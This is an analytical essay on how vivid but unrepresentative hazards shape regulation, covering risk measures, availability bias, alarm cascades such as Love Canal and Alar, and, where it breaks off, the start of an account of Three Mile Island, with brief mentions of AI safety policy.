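# Regulation shaped by vivid but unrepresentative hazards: nuclear power, GM crops, Y2K and AI

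## What it means for regulation to match the risk

Governments regulate many hazards, and the ones that frighten people most are often not the ones that kill most. Terrorism killed 16 people in the United States in 2023, while heart disease kills nearly 2,000 Americans every day. Our World in Data's *Does the news reflect what we die from?* (2025) compared causes of death with their coverage in three large American news outlets. Heart disease and cancer accounted for 56% of the deaths from the 15 causes studied but 7% of the coverage. In the *New York Times*, terrorism's share of the coverage was more than 18,000 times its share of the deaths.

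People expect regulation, unlike news coverage, to be in proportion to harm, because money and staff that go to one hazard are not available for another. Critics of regulation have long argued that frightening events and stories drive lawmaking much as they drive news, and that the resulting rules prevent less harm than the same effort would have prevented elsewhere. They have said this of nuclear safety rules after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, of precautionary rules for genetically modified crops, and of the worldwide repair of computer systems that could not handle dates after 1999 (the "Y2K" problem). Others reject the criticism in all three cases. There is now a similar argument about artificial intelligence, where some complain that lawmakers pay too much attention to small, visible harms and others that they pay too much attention to dramatic scenarios such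 as human extinction.

### The basic terms

A hazard is something that can cause harm, however unlikely that harm is. Risk is the harm weighted by its probability. The simplest measure of risk is expected harm, which is the sum of each possible outcome's harm multiplied by its probability. The Society for Risk Analysis (2018), a professional body, lists a version with three factors in its glossary: the probability that the hazard occurs, the probability that people or property are exposed if it does, and the expected damage if they are. A venomous snake is the same hazard in a locked tank as in a playground, but the risk is much greater in the playground. The society's experts add that no such number is the risk itself, and that expected harm is informative for large populations and for individual risk "but not otherwise".

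Salience is how readily a hazard comes to mind. Legibility is how easily the public and officials can see and understand it. Hazards that have one often have the other, but not always. Heart disease is highly legible, since doctors diagnose it and statisticians count it, but it has little salience. In the 1980s, toxic chemicals were salient but poorly understood. Chemical waste was near the top of American polls on environmental worries. Yet the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had toxicological knowledge of only several hundred of the thousands of potentially toxic chemicals on the market, according to the head of its policy analysis office, Morgenstern (1987), in *Priority-Setting at the Environmental Protection Agency, and Comparative Analysis of Environmental Problems*. Morgenstern also recalled that when EPA opened in 1970, its most pressing problems were obvious ones, such as soot,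 smoke and raw sewage. Later problems, such as radon in houses and the build-up of carbon dioxide, were harder to evaluate.

Wei Dai applied the idea to AI in *Legible vs Illegible AI Safety Problems* (2025). Dai calls a problem legible if company leaders and policymakers find it obvious or can understand it, and so are unlikely to allow a system's release while the problem remains open. Several commenters doubted that understanding a problem would make them block a release, pointing out that companies already release systems with well-known problems. This fair objection is a reason to define legibility by what people can see and understand, without assuming how they will respond.

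An unrepresentative hazard is one that gives a false picture of where most of a technology's expected harm lies. If most of the expected harm from cars comes from ordinary collisions, a parked car bursting into flames is a real but unrepresentative hazard. A law to prevent such fires might still be worth having, and would be a mistake only if it took effort away from something that mattered more. Judging when that happens requires a standard.

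### The standard of calibration

Suppose a government spends effort eᵢ on hazard i, where effort means public money and staff, plus whatever the rules cost companies and consumers. Let Bᵢ(eᵢ) be the harm that effort averts. With a fixed budget, the government wants to maximize the sum of the Bᵢ.

If the last unit of effort on one hazard averts less harm than an extra unit would avert on another, then moving that unit prevents more harm at no extra cost. The government can go on making such moves until the last unit averts the same harm everywhere:

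B₁′(e₁) = B₂′(e₂) = B₃′(e₃) = …

where B′ is the additional harm averted by one more small unit of effort. Economists call this equating benefits at the margin. Gould and Thaler (1980), in *Public Policy Toward Life Saving*, described it as one of the two pieces of advice that health economists generally gave to policymakers, usually with a list of programmes that differed enormously in their cost per life saved.

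Suppose a regulator has 100 units of effort to divide between two hazards, one vivid and one dull. Spending e units on a hazard averts harm B = c√e, where c is 1 for the vivid hazard and 3 for the dull one. The square root gives diminishing returns, since four times the effort averts only twice the harm. The total harm averted is greatest when the slope, c/(2√e), is the same for both hazards. This happens when effort is proportional to c², a ratio of 1 to 9, so the best split is 10 units on the vivid hazard and 90 on the dull one.

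| Effort on vivid / dull hazard | Harm averted, vivid | Harm averted, dull | Total | Loss against best split |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 / 90 | 3.2 | 28.5 | 31.6 | none |
| 0 / 100 | 0 | 30.0 | 30.0 | 5% |
| 50 / 50 | 7.1 | 21.2 | 28.3 | 11% |
| 90 / 10 | 9.5 | 9.5 | 19.0 | 40% |
| 100 / 0 | 10.0 | 0 | 10.0 | 68% |

Reversing the best split between the vivid hazard and the dull one loses 40% of the protection that the same budget could have provided. At the reversed split, moving a unit of effort from the vivid hazard to the dull one averts about nine times as much harm as it allows. Smaller mistakes lose much less protection. An even split loses only 11%, so showing that effort is somewhat misallocated is not enough to show that the loss is large. Even the best split gives the vivid hazard some effort, because the first few units spent on it avert a lot of harm.

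The constant c measures how much harm regulatory effort can prevent, not the size of the hazard. A huge hazard that no rule can reduce has a c of zero and should get no regulatory effort, while a modest hazard with a cheap remedy should get a good deal. Regulation is miscalibrated when the effort spent on a hazard does not match the harm that effort can prevent, and a count of deaths alone is not enough to establish such a mismatch.

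The standard also depends on diminishing returns. If a protective measure does nothing until it is complete, like a sea wall with a gap in it, dividing the budget to equalize the margins may be the worst choice, and finishing one wall would be better than half-building two. The best split can also change over time. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) applies the equal-margin condition to an AI developer dividing computing power between safety research and paying customers. In its baseline model, the best plan puts safety work early relative to customer use. The value of that work depends partly on the hazard still ahead, which shrinks as time passes.

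A deeper objection concerns what to count as harm. Gould and Thaler imagined a society of 25 people, ten with a 20% chance of survival and fifteen with a 70% chance. A treatment can raise the chance of survival by ten percentage points for either group, but not both, at the same cost. Treating the healthier group saves 1.5 lives on average, and treating the sicker group saves one. But if each person has $10 to spend, the sicker group would together pay up to $60.50 for the treatment and the healthier group at most $42.75, because people close to death value an extra chance of living more highly. A policy that follows what people would pay therefore saves fewer lives. Whether that policy is miscalibrated depends on whether it was meant to maximise lives saved or willingness to pay. Gould and Thaler also found that the conflict disappears if everyone decides before knowing who will fall ill.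 Regulators usually write rules before anybody knows who the victims would be, so expected lives saved is a more defensible measure for regulation than for treating people who are already sick.

### Too much, too little, or the wrong hazards

How much to spend in total is a separate question from how to divide it. The total is right when the last unit of effort averts harm worth what the unit costs. In the example, with 100 units split 10/90, the last unit averts about 0.16 units of harm. Suppose a unit of effort also costs society that much. If the government spent 400 units and divided them perfectly, the last one would avert only 0.08, half of its cost, so there would be too much regulation. If it spent 25, the last unit would avert 0.32, so there would be too little. Splitting 100 units 90/10 gets the total right but puts most of the effort on the wrong hazards.

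People who agree that a rule is badly calibrated may disagree about whether to cut regulation, add more, or shift it from one hazard to another. Evidence that a rule for a vivid hazard costs more than it is worth doesn't show that society regulates too much overall, because a less vivid hazard may have hardly any rules.

The best-known attempt to find misplaced effort within one agency is EPA's study of its own work. In 1986 and 1987, about 75 of its managers and experts ranked 31 environmental problems by cancer risk, other health risk, ecological damage and other harms such as damage to visibility and materials. Morgenstern reported that the rankings did not match the agency's priorities very well. EPA put little effort into indoor radon, other indoor air pollution, ozone depletion and global warming, which posed relatively high risks, and a great deal into hazardous waste sites and underground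 storage tanks, which posed medium or low risks. Its priorities were closer to public opinion than to the estimated risks. *Reducing Risk* (1990), a review by EPA's Science Advisory Board, likewise found "little correlation" between the resources devoted to different problems and the risks they posed, and recommended that EPA aim at the greatest opportunities for reducing risk.

This is decent evidence of misplaced effort, though not proof. The experts had to fill large gaps in the data with their own judgement. They also left out how controllable each risk was, so in the terms above they estimated the remaining harm, not the slope of B. Morgenstern admitted this but strongly suspected that moving resources would help anyway, because returns diminish and the first steps on a neglected problem, such as research and public education, tend to be cheap. That seems plausible for radon but less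 obvious for global warming, where most of the cost comes after the first steps. The experts also set aside whether people run a risk voluntarily and whether it falls on them fairly, and some of the public's worry about waste sites may have been about those questions.

### When the past is a poor guide

Counting past deaths is a reasonably good way to judge whether regulation matches the risk when a hazard strikes often, but it can fail completely for rare catastrophes.

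Suppose hazard A kills 10 people every year, and hazard B has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of killing a million. B's expected toll is 1,000 deaths a year, 100 times that of A. But the chance that B kills no one in 50 years is 0.999 to the 50th power, or about 95%, so a 50-year record would most likely show 500 deaths from A and none from B. In the other 5% of cases, the record would instead overstate B's risk, since even one disaster in 50 years averages 20,000 deaths a year, twenty times the expected toll.

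A quiet record is also weak evidence of how small the probability is. If B's yearly chance were 1 in 100,000, its expected toll would equal A's, and 50 quiet years would be 99.95% likely instead of 95%. Those 50 years therefore barely help to distinguish the two probabilities, although the higher one warrants a hundred times as much concern. Regulators have to estimate the probability in other ways, such as from a model of the mechanism, near misses or the behaviour of similar hazards.

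Asteroids are a practical example. Nugent, Andersen and colleagues (2025), in *Placing the Near-Earth Object Impact Probability in Context*, simulated the paths of five million objects over 150 years and found three that hit the Earth. Scaled to the roughly 22,800 real objects thought to be 140 metres across or larger, this gives a yearly chance of about 9 in 100,000, or one impact in about 11,000 years. One more or one fewer hit in the simulation would have changed the estimate to 12 or 6 in 100,000. The harm from an impact is harder to estimate than its probability. Most such objects would do only local damage, but a few could affect the whole world, and Nugent and colleagues caution that an average over all of them can hide the worst cases.

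The expected death toll is even less certain. Scientific American's *Competing Catastrophes* reported an estimate of 91 asteroid deaths a year from a 2010 study by the US National Research Council, which compared them with deaths from shark attacks (three to seven) and traffic accidents (1.2 million). Boslough (2010), a member of one of the study's panels, dissented in *Minority Opinion*, arguing that 91 was an upper bound. About half of those deaths came from impacts large enough to cause a global catastrophe, and that half depended on a low estimate of the asteroid size required. On the best estimate, only an asteroid at least 3 kilometres across would cause one, and astronomers had already found all of those, which put the chance of a global asteroid catastrophe this century at zero. Boslough still wanted policymakers to compare expected tolls when they allocate resources, and objected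 that the committee had removed climate change, at 150,000 deaths a year, from its comparison table.

*Pandemic risk*, an analysis of expected losses from influenza, cites an insurance-industry model that put the yearly chance of an outbreak on the scale of 1918 at between 0.5% and 1.0%. At those rates, the chance of going 50 years without one is 61% to 78%. Because the historical record contains so few examples, *Global health 2050* also draws on researchers' simulations of tens of thousands of possible respiratory pandemics.

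An event can therefore be atypical of the record and still indicate where the expected harm lies. The lack of a precedent is not enough to support a critic's claim that a disaster is unrepresentative. An advocate who imagines a million deaths also needs to give a reason to think the probability is 1 in 1,000 rather than 1 in a billion, because at 1 in a billion B's expected toll falls to one death every thousand years.

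### What would have happened without the rule

The harm that a rule averts is the harm that would have occurred without it minus the harm that did occur, and we can observe only the second. The 16 American deaths from terrorism in 2023 occurred in a country with airport screening and a large counter-terrorism effort, and we cannot tell from that number alone whether the effort was wasted or kept deaths low.

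EPA's experts ran into this problem when they ranked risks, because they assessed each one with existing controls in place. Water pollution from factories and towns posed a relatively low risk to health, but Morgenstern thought this was because of the effort already spent on controlling it, which might have to continue. Hazardous waste also ranked low, but no large past effort could account for that. The two similar scores therefore supported opposite advice, depending on a judgement about how large each risk would be without the controls.

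Disagreement about regulation often comes down to judgements of this kind. Zeckhauser and Shepard (1976), in *Where Now for Saving Lives?*, held that supporters and opponents of nuclear power differed in their predictions of what it would cost and how many people it would harm, not in how much money they would trade for safety. Zeckhauser and Shepard found this encouraging because better predictions could in principle end the disagreement. Better predictions are more likely to settle a dispute about a policy not yet adopted than one about a rule already in force, because nobody can count the accidents that would have happened without the rule.

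## How a vivid event becomes a rule

Legislators and regulators often act after an accident, a crime or a frightening report catches the public's attention, and seldom by working down a list of risks. People come to think the hazard is more likely than they had supposed, the alarm spreads, and officials respond with a rule that outlasts it. Critics of regulation think that errors build up along the way, though they have better evidence for some of these steps than for others. People who respond to a vivid event may also sometimes be learning something that a death count leaves out.

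### Which events get attention

In *The Trouble with Cases*, Schauer and Zeckhauser (2009) argue that the cases that prompt a policy are often unrepresentative of those it will govern. A speed limit applies to every driver, so whoever sets it needs to know the full range of drivers on the road. A policymaker who reacts to one notorious crash has a sample of one, and whatever made the crash notorious probably also made it unusual.

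They work this out in most detail for American courts. Many events cause no dispute, many disputes never become lawsuits, many lawsuits settle, many losers do not appeal, and many appeals produce no published opinion. Because litigation is expensive, ordinary cases are more likely than extreme ones to drop out at every stage. A tobacco company might settle two dozen claims, accept the verdict in a dozen more, and appeal the one in which the smoker had ignored the clearest warnings. Lawyers for smokers likewise appeal on behalf of their most sympathetic client.

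These choices compound. Suppose 5% of events are extreme, and an ordinary event is half as likely as an extreme one to get through each of the five stages. An ordinary event is then 1/32 as likely as an extreme one to end in a published opinion, and extreme events make up 63% of the opinions.

Schauer and Zeckhauser's main example is *New York Times v. Sullivan*, a 1964 Supreme Court case. An Alabama official had won $500,000 over mostly trivial errors in a civil rights advertisement, although it was doubtful that the advertisement had damaged his reputation. The Court responded with a rule that makes it very hard for any public official to win a libel suit, even in more ordinary cases, such as when a newspaper wrongly accuses a local official of financial misconduct. Schauer and Zeckhauser doubt that the Court would have written this rule if it had been deciding an ordinary case, though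 they allow that it may be a good rule anyway.

Legislatures can choose their subjects more freely than courts, but they also make rules from single cases. Many American laws are named after victims, such as Megan's Law, which requires released sex offenders to register with local authorities. The Brady Law on gun control is named after President Reagan's press secretary, who was wounded in an attempt to assassinate Reagan. Gun control, however, is mostly aimed at professional criminals and domestic violence. Legislators may well know that a case is untypical and still find it easiest to give an outraged public what it wants.

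Schauer and Zeckhauser explain how a mismatch can arise, but they do not count how many rules fit well or badly. They admit the irony of using striking examples to warn against relying on them. They also accept that strict regulation of the average case is sometimes the best way to prevent a rare but very serious one. This is a large exception, since most of the expected harm from some hazards comes from rare catastrophes. The argument is strongest for frequent harms, where regulators could have looked at the ordinary cases but didn't.

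News editors also selected vivid events long before the internet, and still do. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) describes a study of two newspapers on opposite coasts of the United States. Diseases killed about 16 times as many people as accidents, but the papers ran more than three times as many articles about accidents as about diseases. They also ran about three times as many articles about homicides as about deaths from disease, although deaths from disease were almost 100 times as common.

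### How people revise their sense of the risk

In the 1970s the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described the availability heuristic, the habit of judging how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. *The Laws of Fear* (Sunstein, 2001) recounts their finding that people tend to think more words on a page end in "ing" than have "n" as their second-last letter. This is impossible, because every word that ends in "ing" has an "n" in that position. The shortcut usually works, since common events are easier to remember than rare ones. It fails when something other than frequency, such as a recent disaster or a film, makes an event memorable.

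Slovic and colleagues told college students and members of the League of Women Voters, a civic group, that car accidents killed 50,000 Americans a year, and asked them to estimate the toll from 40 other causes. People generally knew which causes were common and which were rare, but they overestimated rare causes, such as tornadoes and botulism, and underestimated common ones. They thought accidents killed as many people as diseases, but diseases killed about 15 times as many. They also thought homicide killed about as many people as stroke, which killed 11 times as many.

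The estimates had a correlation of about 0.7 with the number of deaths reported in the two newspapers. After allowing for the true death tolls, the correlation was 0.89 for one paper and 0.85 for the other. Slovic and colleagues caution that this does not establish that newspapers caused the errors, since editors may print what readers already care about. People were also far too confident. In a related experiment, 30% gave odds of more than 50 to 1 that homicides outnumber suicides, when suicides were actually more common.

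Just discussing a hazard can have the same effect as an accident. Scientists who publicly raised the remote risks of recombinant DNA research in the 1970s soon regretted it, according to Slovic and colleagues, because the debate made hypothetical dangers easy to imagine. Even reassurance may increase fear if it gives people a clearer picture of what could go wrong.

Availability leads people to misjudge a probability, whereas people showing probability neglect may know the probability well but react to how bad the outcome would be. In 2001, the psychologists Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee asked people what they would pay to avoid a possible $20 penalty. The median answer was $1 when the chance was 1% and $18 when it was 99%. For a painful but harmless electric shock, the median was $7 at 1% and only $10 at 99%.

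Zeckhauser and Sunstein (2009), in *Overreaction to Fearsome Risks*, ran two experiments with Harvard law students. In one, they asked students the most they would pay to eliminate a cancer risk from arsenic in drinking water. They randomly assigned students to four groups, varying whether the risk was 1 in 100,000 or 1 in a million and whether the question just mentioned cancer or described it as "very gruesome and intensely painful". Students chose from seven amounts between $0 and "$800 or more".

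| Risk eliminated | Plain description: mean (median) | Gruesome description: mean (median) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 100,000 | $241 ($100) | $250 ($100) |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | $59 ($25) | $212 ($200) |

If students had valued the risks in proportion to their size, they would have paid ten times as much to remove the larger one. With the plain description, they paid about four times as much on average. With the gruesome description, they paid only 1.2 times as much, and the difference was not statistically significant.

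The gruesome wording hardly changed what students would pay to remove the larger risk, but it more than tripled the average for the smaller one. Based on the averages in the right-hand column, students valued preventing one gruesome cancer at $25 million when the risk was 1 in 100,000 and $212 million when it was 1 in a million. It is reasonable to pay more to avoid a more painful disease, but the disease is equally painful at both probabilities, so pain cannot explain the large difference in value per cancer.

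In the other experiment, students named the price at which they would accept a painful but not dangerous electric shock. The shock was either certain or had a 1% chance, and would come either right after class or a year later. If a student's price was below the sum the experimenters were willing to pay, the experiment would go ahead and the student would receive that sum, so students had no reason to exaggerate.

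Students asked for a median of $50 to accept a shock right after class, whether the shock was certain or had a 1% chance of happening. For a shock a year later, the median was $100 if it was certain and $50 if it had a 1% chance. The averages were much higher, between $661 and $1,966, because a few students asked for enormous sums. None of the differences was statistically significant. Zeckhauser and Sunstein had also expected a year of anxious waiting to raise the price, but they did not find this effect.

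The groups in the two experiments had only 12 to 23 students each, too few to rule out a moderate effect of probability. However, if prices had been proportional to probability, the median for a 1% chance of a shock would have been about 50 cents. Some students may have been charging for the trouble and unease of taking part, which would be much the same at any odds. The results are therefore not precise measurements, though they agree with the earlier study. Someone who ignores probability will do too much about a frightening hazard that is very unlikely but may do too little about one that is quite likely, so the results do not imply that people always overreact.

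### What a death count leaves out

Some apparent errors in how people judge hazards may reflect a different idea of risk. The psychologist Paul Slovic and colleagues asked people to rate hazards on qualities other than the number of deaths, such as how much they dreaded the hazard, whether those exposed had chosen it and could control it, whether the risk was shared fairly, how new it was, and whether it might cause a catastrophe or harm future generations. In *Perception of risk*, Slovic (1987) reduced most of these qualities to two broad ones, dread and unfamiliarity. People most wanted strict regulation of the hazards they dreaded.

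Slovic also argued that an accident can matter more for what it reveals than for the damage it does. Slides from Decision Research, the institute where Slovic worked, call this the accident's "signal value", meaning that people take it as new information about the chance of similar or worse accidents. Their examples are the gas leak at Bhopal in India, the Chernobyl reactor explosion and the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger*.

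Sharply raising a risk estimate after a single accident can be sound reasoning. Suppose there is a 90% chance that a new type of plant averages one serious accident in 10,000 years of operation, and a 10% chance that it averages one in 100 years. If the first plant has an accident in its first year, the probability of the higher accident rate rises from 10% to 92%. The expected rate rises more than eightfold, even if nobody dies. One more car crash would barely change estimates of the danger of driving, because the record already contains millions of crashes.

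An accident can make people more frightened of a technology in some ways but not others. McDaniels (1988), in *Chernobyl's Effects on the Perceived Risks of Nuclear Power*, surveyed a small sample just before and just after the accident. Respondents dreaded nuclear power more afterward, but they rated its risk as less severe and better known.

The behaviour of officials can also affect how risky people think a hazard is. In *Agency Communication, Community Outrage, and Perception of Risk*, Sandman, Miller and colleagues (1993) gave people invented news stories about a hazard. In two of their three experiments, readers rated the risk higher when the story described public meetings full of distrust and controversy. Readers had some reason to worry more, because an evasive agency might be hiding something or might be bad at controlling a chemical, even though a hostile meeting doesn't make the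 chemical more toxic.

Slovic concludes that experts and ordinary people have "rival rationalities", and that each side should respect the other's. EPA found that the public ranked hazardous waste high and radon low, while its experts did the reverse. On this view, the disagreement does not prove that the public was wrong. Families near a waste dump did not agree to have it there, and a company profited from it, whereas radon seeps into basements from the ground and nobody is to blame.

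Sunstein, a legal scholar, accepts that these qualities matter, and calls experts who look only at the number of deaths "genuinely obtuse". But he doubts that the qualities explain most of the gap between expert and public rankings. The qualities came from the researchers' questionnaire rather than from the people who answered it. Someone who wrongly believes a hazard kills thousands will probably also call it dreadful and potentially catastrophic, so the ratings could result from a factual mistake. Some rankings are also hard to explain by consent or fairness. People ranked smoking ninth out of 90 hazards and marijuana 85th, although users choose both.

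Slovic's own experiments also give Sunstein some support. When people learned that a technology had large benefits, they lowered their estimate of its risk, although they had learned nothing about the risk. They seem to have derived both judgments from a general feeling about the technology. Sunstein also cites an example from Howard Margolis, who thinks that people often overreact because they see a hazard but not the benefits of living with it. Parents in New York demanded the removal of asbestos from schools, although experts thought the risk was very small. Many parents changed their minds when it turned out that the work would close the schools for weeks.

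Both sides seem partly right, and the practical question is how much extra weight qualities like consent should get. In its analysis of arsenic in drinking water, EPA tested the effect of valuing the harm 7% more highly because people had not chosen the risk and could not control it. In the earlier example with 100 units of effort, adding 7% to the value of the harm averted from the vivid hazard raises that hazard's best share from 10 units to about 11. An even split would be right only if preventing a given harm from the vivid hazard were worth three times as much as preventing the same harm from the dull one. Giving the vivid hazard 90 units would require it to be worth nine times as much. People may hold values that strong about some hazards, but a regulator should find out before assuming they do.

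Regulators also cannot take the experts' figures as the truth. Slovic and colleagues describe a test in which seven internationally known engineers predicted the height at which an embankment would make its clay foundation fail. Each gave a range that was supposed to have a 50% chance of containing the answer, and all seven ranges missed it. Slovic also found that toxicologists who worked for industry were much more optimistic about chemicals than those in government or universities. Still, toxicologists differed much less from one another than from the public.

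### How alarm spreads

Most people learn about hazards from one another. Kuran and Sunstein (1999), in *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation*, describe two reasons why this can make alarm reinforce itself. The informational reason is that people who know little about a chemical reasonably assume that their worried neighbours know something, and their own worry then becomes evidence for the next person. The reputational reason is that people who privately doubt the danger keep quiet, or claim to share the fear, because they do not want to look stupid or callous.

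Alarm can spread by the informational route even if everyone is honest and sensible. Suppose that people judge in turn whether a site is dangerous. Each has private evidence that is right two times in three, and each hears the earlier verdicts. If the first two people both say "dangerous", the third should agree even if their own evidence points to "safe", because it is outweighed two to one. Everyone after that is in the same position. If the site is safe, there is a 1 in 9 chance that the first two people are both wrong. A thousand people may then agree on a false conclusion, even though their private evidence, if pooled, would almost certainly give the right answer.

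Reputational pressure makes this worse because it leads people to keep their doubts to themselves. A newcomer who hears only from worried people cannot tell which of them are sincere. Kuran and Sunstein call the combined process an availability cascade. Repetition makes the danger easier to bring to mind and so makes it seem more plausible, while doubt becomes riskier to express. Not every public scare is a cascade, because millions of people may react to the same news independently.

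Kuran and Sunstein use the term "availability entrepreneurs" for people who deliberately try to start cascades. They can be activists, companies, journalists or officials, and many sincerely believe in the danger. Kuran and Sunstein do not think they are always harmful, since their methods can also get a neglected problem the attention it deserves.

Their longest example is Love Canal, an abandoned waterway in Niagara Falls, New York. Between 1942 and 1953 the Hooker Chemical Company filled it with more than 21,000 tons of chemical waste, covered the waste with dirt and sold the site to the local school board for $1. A school and a neighbourhood of more than 200 houses were then built. The canal overflowed in 1976 after several wet years, and local newspapers began to report that residents feared for their health. Tests found low levels of carcinogens in nearby basements. The EPA confirmed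 this in early 1978 but reported that the levels were not threatening.

That June Lois Gibbs, a local resident, noticed the stories. She went door to door to organise protests and became president of the homeowners' association. The health department handed out figures it thought reassuring but did not explain them, and residents relied on one another instead. Gibbs kept attention on the story. Her group once took a child's coffin and an adult's coffin to the state capitol, which she described as "a way of keeping us in the news".

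Officials soon had strong reasons to agree with the residents. In August 1978 the state health commissioner declared an emergency, and Governor Hugh Carey, in a close race for re-election, agreed to move 239 families at the state's expense. Scientists who re-examined the evidence began to say people were exaggerating the danger, and Carey toned down his statements. But anyone who questioned the alarming studies risked being accused of joining a cover-up.

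In 1980 a study for the Justice Department reported chromosome abnormalities in 11 of 36 residents. Somebody leaked it before EPA's scientific review, and the *New York Times* put it on the front page. Other scientists later rejected the study as flawed. A panel that Carey had appointed endorsed none of the reports of serious illness, but its conclusion had little effect. In May, residents held two EPA officials hostage, and the next day President Carter ordered the relocation of another 700 families. Later that year Congress passed the Superfund law, which provided $1.6 billion over five years to clean up abandoned waste sites across the country.

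Kuran and Sunstein consider this a very expensive mistake. They say nobody has proved that Love Canal ever posed a significant risk to anyone, and cite follow-up health studies and an EPA survey of 6,000 samples of soil, air and groundwater. Gibbs, by contrast, concluded that government protects people from such poisoning only when they force it to. The history partly supports her, since a company had buried thousands of tons of waste where a school and houses later stood, and residents got little help until they protested. EPA had also started drafting a law on abandoned dumps before the story broke, so the press did not invent the problem Congress was responding to.

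The health studies are also weaker evidence of safety than they may seem. The two relocations covered about 940 families, or perhaps 3,000 people. In a group that size, we would expect three cases in ten years of a cancer that strikes one person in 10,000 each year. If the waste had doubled the rate, we would expect six, but the chance of seeing five or fewer would still be 45%, and that number of cases would not look unusual. Studies of this size could rule out an epidemic but not a moderate increase in a rare disease. This is a reason for caution about Love Canal itself, but it does not show that a national programme was the best use of the money.

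Kuran and Sunstein rely mostly on published histories and on Gibbs's own books, which record what people said in public. Showing that people were hiding their doubts would also require evidence of what they thought in private. About 80% of Americans told pollsters they favoured prompt federal action on waste sites. People have less reason to pretend to a pollster than to their neighbours, so most of this concern was probably sincere. Sunstein later wrote that the informational motive generally matters more than the reputational one, which seems right here.

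A cascade can also end in a defensible result. In 1989 the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, said that Alar, a chemical growers sprayed on apples, would cause cancer in 4,700 to 6,200 preschool children, or about one in 4,200 of those exposed. The television programme *60 Minutes* showed an apple with a skull and crossbones. Demand for apples collapsed, and growers in Washington State lost at least $125 million in six months. The Environmental Protection Agency put the risk at one in 111,000, and later at one in 250,000, but the manufacturer still stopped selling Alar in the United States.

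Kuran and Sunstein call this hysteria, and a United Nations panel found that Alar was not dangerous to people. But the physicians David Rall and Philip Landrigan defended the science behind the scare, and when growers sued the broadcaster, the courts ruled that the growers could not prove its statements false. Even EPA's lowest estimate, combined with the group's own exposure figures, implies roughly 80 to 100 cancers. If that estimate was right, it may well have been worth giving up a chemical that kept apples on the tree longer and made them look better, although the panic was an expensive way to do it.

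### Why officials act

Officials who face a frightened public often feel they have to do something. Action bias is the tendency to prefer doing something to doing nothing, even when acting is not worthwhile. Zeckhauser and Sunstein expect it to be strongest when officials can claim credit for acting or will be blamed for not acting.

The US limit on arsenic in drinking water is one example. Shortly before leaving office in January 2001, the Clinton administration proposed cutting it from 50 parts per billion to 10. The Bush administration suspended the change, then adopted it after a public outcry. By one estimate, the yearly cost per household was 86 cents in the largest water districts and $163 in some of the smallest. A rule based on costs and benefits would have been stricter in big cities than in villages. But the public argument was about whether the government would protect people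 from arsenic, and a single national limit was a simpler answer to that question than limits that varied by place.

A crash can produce the same pressure within weeks. When TWA Flight 800 exploded near New York in 1996, killing all 230 people on board, many people suspected a bomb. Kuran and Sunstein see signs that officials did not believe this but thought a denial would seem callous or reckless. A White House commission proposed new security measures 45 days after its creation, and President Clinton approved most of them within a month. They cost taxpayers an estimated $400 million a year, not counting the costs to airlines and passengers. Investigators later concluded that a fuel tank had exploded. Kuran and Sunstein warned that the measures might cause deaths by making some travellers drive instead of fly.

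They wrote this in 1999. Two years later, hijackers used four airliners to kill almost 3,000 people. The 1996 security measures did not stop them, so the attacks hardly vindicate those measures; a security programme can be badly designed even if the hazard is real. But terrorism against airliners was a larger risk than the quiet years before 2001 suggested.

Political scientists call an event that suddenly pushes a problem up the political agenda a focusing event. Thomas Birkland, who compared hurricanes, earthquakes, oil spills and nuclear accidents in *After Disaster* (1997), found that the effect depends a good deal on whether organised groups are ready to use the event. Superfund fits this finding because EPA already had a draft and Gibbs had an organisation. An event often gives politicians a reason to pass an existing proposal, so how well the rule fits the risk depends on the quality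 of that proposal as well as on the event.

Officials may also overreact on purpose, choosing a response too strong for the hazard in order to reassure people or show resolve. Zeckhauser and Sunstein compare this to mounted police, who may catch fewer criminals than officers in cars but make residents feel safer. Moshe Maor, a political scientist who studies disproportionate policy responses, defines an overreaction as a policy whose costs to society exceed its benefits, whether measurable or perceived. Fear is itself a harm, so a measure that relieves it has some value. But a measure meant to reassure people can also frighten them, since a guard at every college door reminds students of shootings each time they go in.

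### Why the rule stays

Private precautions tend to fade with the memory of a disaster. After an earthquake, purchases of earthquake insurance rise sharply and then steadily fall. Laws are more likely to outlast public interest because most stay in force until a legislature repeals them, whereas an insurance policy lapses unless its owner renews it.

Kuran and Sunstein add that people who come to doubt the danger have little reason to speak up, because doing so would make them unpopular and probably change nothing. Younger people, who never saw the original dispute, learn the version that won. Public worry about waste sites outlasted the dispute over Love Canal, and Congress added $6.9 billion to Superfund in 1986 and $5.1 billion in 1990. A law also gives the groups that campaigned for it new occasions to raise the alarm, such as hearings and reports.

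The risk of blame also discourages repeal. An official who repeals a safety rule may be blamed for the next accident and will get little credit for the money saved. If no accident has happened since the rule began, its supporters can say it is working.

Governments do sometimes withdraw such rules. American agencies once had to discuss the worst possible case when they assessed the environmental effects of a project. Environmental groups favoured the requirement, partly because a vivid worst case would alarm the public. The government later replaced it with a rule that lets agencies leave out remote and speculative events, and the Supreme Court upheld the change in 1989. Support can also collapse quickly when the people who demanded a measure have to bear the burden of it, as happened with the New York parents who turned against asbestos removal. Superfund's costs were much less visible to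 most of its supporters. Kuran and Sunstein argue from cases like these and do not count how many rules outlast the fears that produced them, so their work does not establish how common the problem is.

It can also make economic sense to keep a rule that should never have passed. Suppose a safety system costs $100 million to build and $1 million a year to run, lasts 20 years, and prevents $5 million of harm a year. It is not worth building, because the harm it prevents, minus running costs, comes to only $80 million over its lifetime. But once companies have built it, scrapping it would save $1 million a year in running costs and allow $5 million a year in harm.

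## Nuclear power after Three Mile Island: safety rules and rising costs

The accident at Three Mile Island released almost no radiation, as critics of nuclear regulation often point out. They also say it led to rules so expensive that Americans went on burning coal. The effect of those rules on costs is harder to establish, and their effect on deaths is even harder to establish.

### The accident and the response

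At about 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, a fault stopped the pumps that fed water to the steam generators of Unit 2 at Three Mile Island, near Middletown, Pennsylvania. The reactor shut down automatically, but its fuel kept producing heat. A relief valve opened to lower the pressure in the cooling system and then stuck open, so cooling water escaped as steam.

According to the *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident* from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, control room instruments indicated that the valve had closed. No gauge showed how much water covered the fuel, and the operators inferred from the level in another tank that there was plenty. They cut back the emergency cooling water, and part of the core melted.

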